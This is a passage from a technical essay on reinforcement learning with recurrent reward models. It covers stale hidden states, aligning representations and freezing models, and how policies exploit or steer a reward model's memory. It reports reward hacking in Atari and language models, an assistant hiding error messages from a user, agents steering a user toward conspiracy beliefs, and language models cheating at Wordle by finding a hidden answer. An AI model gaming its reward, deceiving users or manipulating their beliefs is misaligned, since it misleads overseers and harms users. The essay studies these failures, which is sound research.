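World-model agents provide the best reason for optimism. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a recurrent model of its environment and trains a policy that takes the model's internal state as input. The model keeps training throughout, so the meaning of that input keeps changing. The agent still learned more than 150 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters.

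The design lets the policy adapt soon after the model changes. The policy trains on imagined episodes from the latest version of the model, so its training inputs always use the model's current representation. Both networks change in small steps, and neither changes for long while the other stays fixed.

DreamerV3's world model differs from a reward model in two ways. It learns from every step the agent takes, whereas labels for a reward model are scarce and arrive in batches. It also has to predict what the agent will observe, so the data constrain much of its internal state. A reward model has to predict only rewards, which may leave much of its hidden state free to drift. Still, DreamerV3 suggests that a policy can adapt to a changing memory if it trains throughout the change. A developer could imitate this by spreading a reward model's update over many small steps and training the policy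 between them, but would have to refresh the buffer more often.

### How long the values stay wrong

A refreshed buffer doesn't refresh the value function. If an update moves the optimal action values by at most Δ, the estimates can suddenly be off by that much. A full sweep of exact Q-learning updates, one for every pair (s, h) and action, reduces the largest error at least to γ times its previous size. With k sweeps between updates, the largest error settles at no more than

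Δ / (1 − γᵏ)

just after an update, and γᵏ times that just before the next one. The table compares two schedules for γ = 0.99, one with ten small updates and one with a single update ten times as large.

| Schedule | Δ | Sweeps between updates | Error after an update | Error before the next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Rare | 10 | 500 | 10.1 | 0.07 | 2 |

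The averages are equal because the total change and the total number of sweeps are the same. But rare updates leave time for the values to become accurate before the agent's next change, which matters if developers want to evaluate or deploy the policy at that point. With frequent updates, the error never falls below 1.5 in this calculation.

Rare updates look even better if much of the change is random drift. Ten random changes of size 1 partly cancel and typically add up to about 3.2, which would lower the rare schedule's average to about 0.6. Retraining from scratch also favours rare updates, because each run scrambles the hidden state even when few labels have been added.

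*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of their 2022 work, gives a rule for avoiding unnecessary updates. When rewards are noisy, almost every episode contradicts the current machine slightly, and standard methods either find no machine that fits or build a huge one that fits the noise. The paper's algorithm accepts any reward within a known distance of the expected one. When a reward falls outside that range, the algorithm either corrects the machine's reward parameters or infers a new machine. A developer of a recurrent reward model could likewise wait to update the model until its errors on new labels exceed the usual noise.

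### Fresh data and an outdated policy

On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from recent behaviour, then discard it. If the reward model stays fixed while the agent collects each batch and learns from it, the data contains no stale hidden states or rewards. *PEBBLE* notes that Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms for this reason in their 2017 work on human preferences, and that these algorithms need many more samples than off-policy ones.

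Fresh data do not help much if the policy has stopped doing anything useful. After the change from model A to model B, the corridor policy goes right at once and earns nothing. Even if it makes a random move 10% of the time, and so departs from its rule on 5% of its moves, it earns a reward in only about one episode in 210. An agent that moves entirely at random earns one in 28% of episodes. The old policy is a far worse starting point than a random one because it almost always makes the wrong move it has learned.

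That is an argument for resetting the part of the policy that reads h. If the corridor policy keeps its rule of going right from K and moves at random elsewhere, it earns some reward in 44% of episodes. In a neural network, the developer could reset the weights that connect h to the first layer and keep the weights that connect the environment state. How well this works would depend on how much the later layers rely on particular values of h. If the update was small, a reset also discards knowledge that was still nearly correct.

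### Aligning new hidden states with old ones

The alignment that made the value bound usable can also preserve what the policy knows. While refreshing the buffer, the developer can fit a matrix W and a vector b that translate the new hidden states into the old ones:

minimise Σ ‖ W h_new + b − h_old ‖².

The policy then receives W h_new + b instead of h_new. In the corridor, the fit gives W = −1 and b = 0, which restores the old policy's return. For a hidden state with 64 components, the fit is routine and adds almost no computation to the refresh.

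The data have to include the distinctions the model must learn. If every stored episode in the corridor went straight to T, the hidden state would never change, and the developer could not learn from the fit what the sign means. The developer should also fit each new model to the same fixed reference, because small errors would accumulate if each model were matched only to the previous one.

Even a perfect translation into the old coordinates can leave out information that only the new model records. If the old model recorded only the key, and the new one also records whether the agent has opened a box, the translated vector has no place for the box, so the policy can't learn to use that information. The developer can fix this by adding the untranslated hidden state as another input and setting the weights on that input to zero at first. The policy then starts out behaving exactly as before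 and can gradually learn to use the new information.

The size of the leftover error helps decide between alignment and a reset. If the translation accounts for nearly all of the old hidden state, alignment is likely to preserve the policy's behaviour. If it doesn't, the update has changed what the memory holds, and no change of coordinates will restore the old input. Comparing the actions the policy chooses from old and translated hidden states provides a direct check, since even a small error can change the action when the policy is close to switching between actions.

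### Freezing the reward model

Developers can avoid all these difficulties by freezing the reward model before they train the policy, as Early and colleagues did. The usual objection is that a policy will exploit a frozen model's mistakes once its behaviour moves outside the model's training data.

Memory gives the policy additional ways to exploit errors in the reward model. Suppose a reward model for the corridor counts the steps the agent has spent in K and gives that number as the reward for each step in T. If no labelled trajectory spent more than one step in K, the model fits every label exactly. A policy that stays in K for n steps has 4 − n steps left in T, so its return under the model is n(4 − n). Training therefore teaches the agent to spend two steps in K instead of one, which raises the return under the model from 3 to 4 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.

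Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in Atari games in 2018, when they trained new agents on frozen reward models. In some games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score fell. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept approaching a key without picking it up. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2022, using a large reward model in place of the human judge. They fitted smaller reward models to the large model's labels and trained policies on the smaller ones. As the policies trained, their score from the large model rose and then fell.

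The objection is a good reason not to freeze the reward model permanently, but it doesn't require updating the model while the policy trains. Developers can freeze the model for a round, stop before the policy drifts too far, label the new behaviour, and retrain the model before the next round. The product MDP then stays fixed within each round. Retraining changes the model's hidden state only between rounds, when developers can refresh the buffer and align or reset the policy's input.

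They can also freeze only the memory. If h₀ and δ stay fixed and only the reward function R changes, every hidden state in the buffer remains correct. The new reward for a stored transition is then R_new(s, a, h′), which can be computed without rerunning the memory, so PEBBLE's method of relabelling single transitions works again. In the example with the count, one label for an agent that waited in K could teach R to give 1 whenever the count is at least 1, without changing the memory.

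Retraining only R takes the least work of the repairs that still let developers correct mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake if doing so requires information the memory doesn't record. If the judge wants the agent to lose the key after pushing against a wall, and the memory doesn't record such pushes, no change to R will be enough. Developers could therefore retrain R in most rounds, and retrain the memory only when refitting R still leaves errors on new labels.

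### A policy that never reads the hidden state

A recurrent policy with its own memory avoids changes of coordinates. It would earn 3 in the corridor before and after the switch from model A to model B, because the two models give the same rewards. It has to adapt only when the rewards change.

An off-policy learner still has to refresh the buffer in that case, because the stored rewards depend on the reward model's hidden state even though the policy doesn't see it. The policy's memory also goes stale as its weights change, the problem R2D2 addresses.

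An update would still disrupt a critic that reads h, but only during training, and developers could reset or align the critic without changing the policy's input. This arrangement may be worth the extra difficulty of training a recurrent policy if they expect to update the reward model's memory many times. For only one or two updates, rerunning the model and aligning its hidden states is likely to take less work.

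## Policies that steer the reward model's hidden state

In the product MDP, the agent's actions change both the environment and the hidden state, so a policy can get more reward by steering the hidden state. Usually the designer wants this. For example, a trip to K gives no reward in itself, and the agent goes there only because the trip changes h from 0 to 1. But training can also lead the agent to hidden states for which the reward model's output is wrong. If the hidden state represents a person's mood or bias, the agent may learn to influence the person instead of doing the task well.

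### Drift over long episodes

Early and colleagues found an error of this kind in their best reward model for the Key task. They ran the model on a hand-written trajectory in which the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there. The hidden state gradually moved from the region for being in the treasure zone without the key to the region for being there with it.

They suspect that the error comes from a gap in the training data. They had made sure that enough trajectories reached the treasure with the key, but not that enough reached it without the key, so a long stay in the treasure zone almost always coincided with having the key. The test shows that the error exists, but not that a trained agent would exploit it, and their agents did well on this task.

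In the corridor, suppose each step in T without the key raises h by 0.3, and the model gives a reward of 1 in T once h is at least 0.5. An agent that goes straight to T then gets a return of 4 under the model, compared with 3 for fetching the key, although its true return is 0.

Slower drift may show up only in longer episodes. If the model needs ten steps in T to make the mistake, it makes no errors in six-step episodes. In a 100-step episode, fetching the key earns 97 under the model and going straight to T earns 90. Fetching the key is still best, but an agent that has learned to ignore the key would gain only 7 by fetching it.

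The reward model's memory can also fade. Suppose h starts at 1 when the agent collects the key and then shrinks by 1% per step, and the model treats anything below 0.1 as "no key". After 200 steps h is still about 0.13, so a developer who tests the model on 200-step episodes finds nothing wrong. After about 230 steps the rewards stop, and a policy trained on longer episodes learns to go back to K for a key it already has.

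*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a related problem with a transformer reward model. The model was trained on 200-step trajectories and failed to label 1,000-step ones properly, and cutting the long trajectories into pieces made the rewards periodic. The paper's method uses a memoryless reward model, which gave more stable results.

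Training on whole trajectories would train the reward model's memory on the lengths it has to handle later. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also compares whole trajectories, but because preferences simulated from the summed rewards of short segments match human judgements poorly. However, comparing whole trajectories makes it harder for the reward model to identify which steps deserve credit.

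### Does showing the policy the hidden state make this worse?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Training favours whatever raises the reward model's output, whether or not that output is right.
2. The output depends on the hidden state, which the policy's actions can move.
3. Some hidden states produce undeserved reward, because the labelled trajectories never reached them or because they stand for a judge's mood or bias.
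4. A policy that reads the hidden state can tell how close it is to such a state and choose its actions accordingly.

The policy can therefore collect undeserved reward more reliably. For example, an assistant that reads an estimate of its user's mood could cheer the user up just before asking for a rating. Giving the policy an extra input can never lower the best possible return under the reward model, because the policy could ignore the input, but it may lower the true return.

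Exploitation doesn't require the fourth premise, because a policy gradient makes actions more likely if high rewards follow them, even if they earn those rewards by changing a hidden state the policy can't see. A policy with its own memory may also be able to reconstruct h from the history. Some exploits require no memory, such as always going right in the drift example.

Research on human judges supports the idea that a policy can learn to influence a hidden state it never observes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software for a user who sees only part of what it does. If the user takes the absence of error messages as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding them. The assistant never observes the user's beliefs, but its reward depends on them. Kausik and colleagues prove that replacing each unseen internal state with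 its probabilities given the visible history doesn't change a policy's expected return. A policy that sees only this history therefore still gets the full benefit of influencing the judge.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests whether a policy reconstructs the state, using a hidden automaton that tracks, for instance, whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent gets a reward only at the end. The experiments separate earning reward from representing the automaton's state, because an agent might do one without the other.

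To test both positions, suppose the corridor's reward model counts the steps the agent has spent in K, up to 2. No labelled trajectory reaches a count of 2. The model correctly gives a reward of 1 per step in T when the count is 1, but it gives 5 per step when the count is 2. The last column is for a different true rule, in which a second step in K breaks the key.

| Policy's input | Return under the model | True return | True return if the key breaks |
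|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and hidden state | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Cell and time | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Cell only | 1.47 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The policy that sees the hidden state waits in K for one extra step and then spends two steps in T. A policy with a clock does the same without seeing the hidden state. The policy in the last row has to choose at random. It goes left from S with probability 0.57, stays in K with probability 0.19 and always goes right in T.

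Hiding both the count and the time prevents most of the exploitation, but it also prevents most of the intended behaviour. The policy that sees the hidden state still has the higher true return when the extra step in K only wastes time, but it has the lower one when the extra step breaks the key. Hiding the memory is therefore most justified when the reward model's mistakes are harmful and the policy has no other way to keep track of what it has done.

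Many agents have their own memory that lasts between episodes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models with such a memory on ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Three of the five cheated. They often took several games to discover the trick, but after cheating once they almost always did so again. This may be partly because some runs were more prone to cheating from the start. The memory belonged to the agents, not to a reward model, so hiding a reward model's state would not have removed it.

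### Defences against errors in the hidden state

To keep a policy from exploiting a reward model's mistakes, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends collecting comparisons that cover what the trained policy is likely to do, and watching for extreme rewards and large departures from a reference policy.

For a recurrent reward model, the data have to cover combinations of environment state and hidden state. In the drift example, the agent stands in T, which is common in the training data, but without the key. Checking the environment state alone would reveal nothing unusual.

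Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust rewards on which they disagree. Suppose three models of the corridor fit every label but give different rewards for the unseen count of 2, namely 5, 1 and 0 per step in T. If the policy trains on their average, which is 2, waiting in K for a second step still earns 4 and beats the correct policy's 3. If it trains on the lowest of the three rewards, waiting earns nothing and the agent fetches the key normally. However, this caution also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar behaviour that would have been better.

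*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a theoretical version, in which the policy does as well as possible under the least favourable reward model that is still plausible given the data. In practice, the method puts the rewards from several memoryless models on a common scale and averages them. Without this scaling, the average score on nine locomotion datasets fell from 82.88 to 80.30.

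When the models are recurrent, a per-step penalty for disagreement between them depends on every model's hidden state, so the policy needs all of those states as input for the task to remain Markovian. The models may also have the same error. If they all train on data in which long stays in T are correlated with having the key, they may all drift in the same direction.

A designer could instead penalise hidden states that are far from any in the training data. In the example with the count, a penalty of more than 1.75 for each step with a count of 2 makes the extra wait unprofitable. But the penalty doesn't stop drift, because drift ends in a familiar hidden state. In Early and colleagues' test, the hidden state ended up in the region for an agent that has the key and is in the treasure zone, and such states are common in the data. Only the path to that region was unusual, so the penalty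 would have to cover unusual changes in the hidden state as well as unusual values.

### When the hidden state belongs to a person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the dynamic reward MDP to study agents that can change what people want. The person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ, and θ may also affect the environment, so the watching-only condition need not hold. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, even one where the person was in a different state.

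In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 per step before he believes them and +100 per step afterwards. If his state at the start of each step determines the score, three steps of conspiracy theories give a total reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues show that for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is always to show him the theories.

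Early and colleagues' model updates its hidden state h before it computes the reward. If h recorded Bob's beliefs, even the first step would earn +100, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would convert him.

Shortening the horizon isn't a general solution. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of tasks with one irreversible change, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it raises the long-run average reward. But an agent with a short horizon can ignore later costs. Clickbait, for example, gets attention now and loses the user's trust later, so only an agent that plans ahead has a reason to avoid it.

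If the policy receives θ as an input, the task becomes Markovian, but this doesn't settle whose judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, Bob doesn't believe in the theories at first, and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | What scores each step | Show Bob the theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's state at that step | Always | Often rewards influence |
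| Final reward | The person's state at the end | Always | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's state at the start | Never | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The states the person would have had without the agent | Never | Doesn't value improvements the agent could bring about |
| Constrained real-time | The current state, but the agent must not alter how the person's states develop | Never | May rule out almost any action |
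| Myopic | The current state, with no regard for later steps | Never | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All states, none of which may rank the policy below doing nothing | Never | May allow only inaction |

The labels determine which objective a recurrent reward model represents. If people rate each step as it happens, the model learns something close to real-time reward. If they rate the whole trajectory afterwards, as in Early and colleagues' set-up, the model learns something closer to final reward, and its step rewards only divide the overall rating among the steps.

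Constrained real-time reward strictly limits hidden-state movement. Applied to the corridor's h, it would require the key status to develop as if the agent had done nothing, so the agent could never fetch the key and its return would be 0. A limit that applied to mood but not to the key would be more useful, but a reward model's training doesn't label which parts of the hidden vector represent mood and which represent the key.

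The rewards don't reveal it either. Carroll and colleagues describe a personal trainer who can nudge Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired and welcomes them once she has energy. The example is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between being very cautious and judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. They also argue that leaving preference change out of the model does not solve the problem, because most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences anyway. The same objection applies to hiding a mood estimate from the policy while still training the policy on rewards that depend on that estimate.

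### Should an agent maximise a biased rating?

Early and colleagues raise this question with a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings. Suppose the ratings follow the peak-end rule. Plan A has three days with pleasantness 4, 4 and 4, and plan B has three days with 0, 5 and 5. Plan A has the higher total, 12 to 10, but plan B gets the higher rating, 5 to 4, so an agent that maximises ratings books plan B.

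This choice is defensible because the rating is the customer's own verdict, and the memory lasts longer than the holiday and may guide the next booking. An agent that corrected the rating would replace the customer's opinion with the designer's theory of a good holiday.

But the customer also has to live through the bad day. A planner that knows the best moment so far can tell when a day won't affect the final rating. After a day that scored 5, any later day before the last adds nothing unless it scores more than 5, so the planner has no reason to spend money on it. The customer never asked for neglected days and might object on learning how the planner chose them.

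Early and colleagues connect the question to the differences between experienced and remembered utility, and between what people want and what they want to want. Removing the bias means choosing what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, and the designer would need to know the unbiased judgement. Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behaviour. The customer could choose between the two plans before the holiday, after seeing what each day involves, but that judgement can also be biased.
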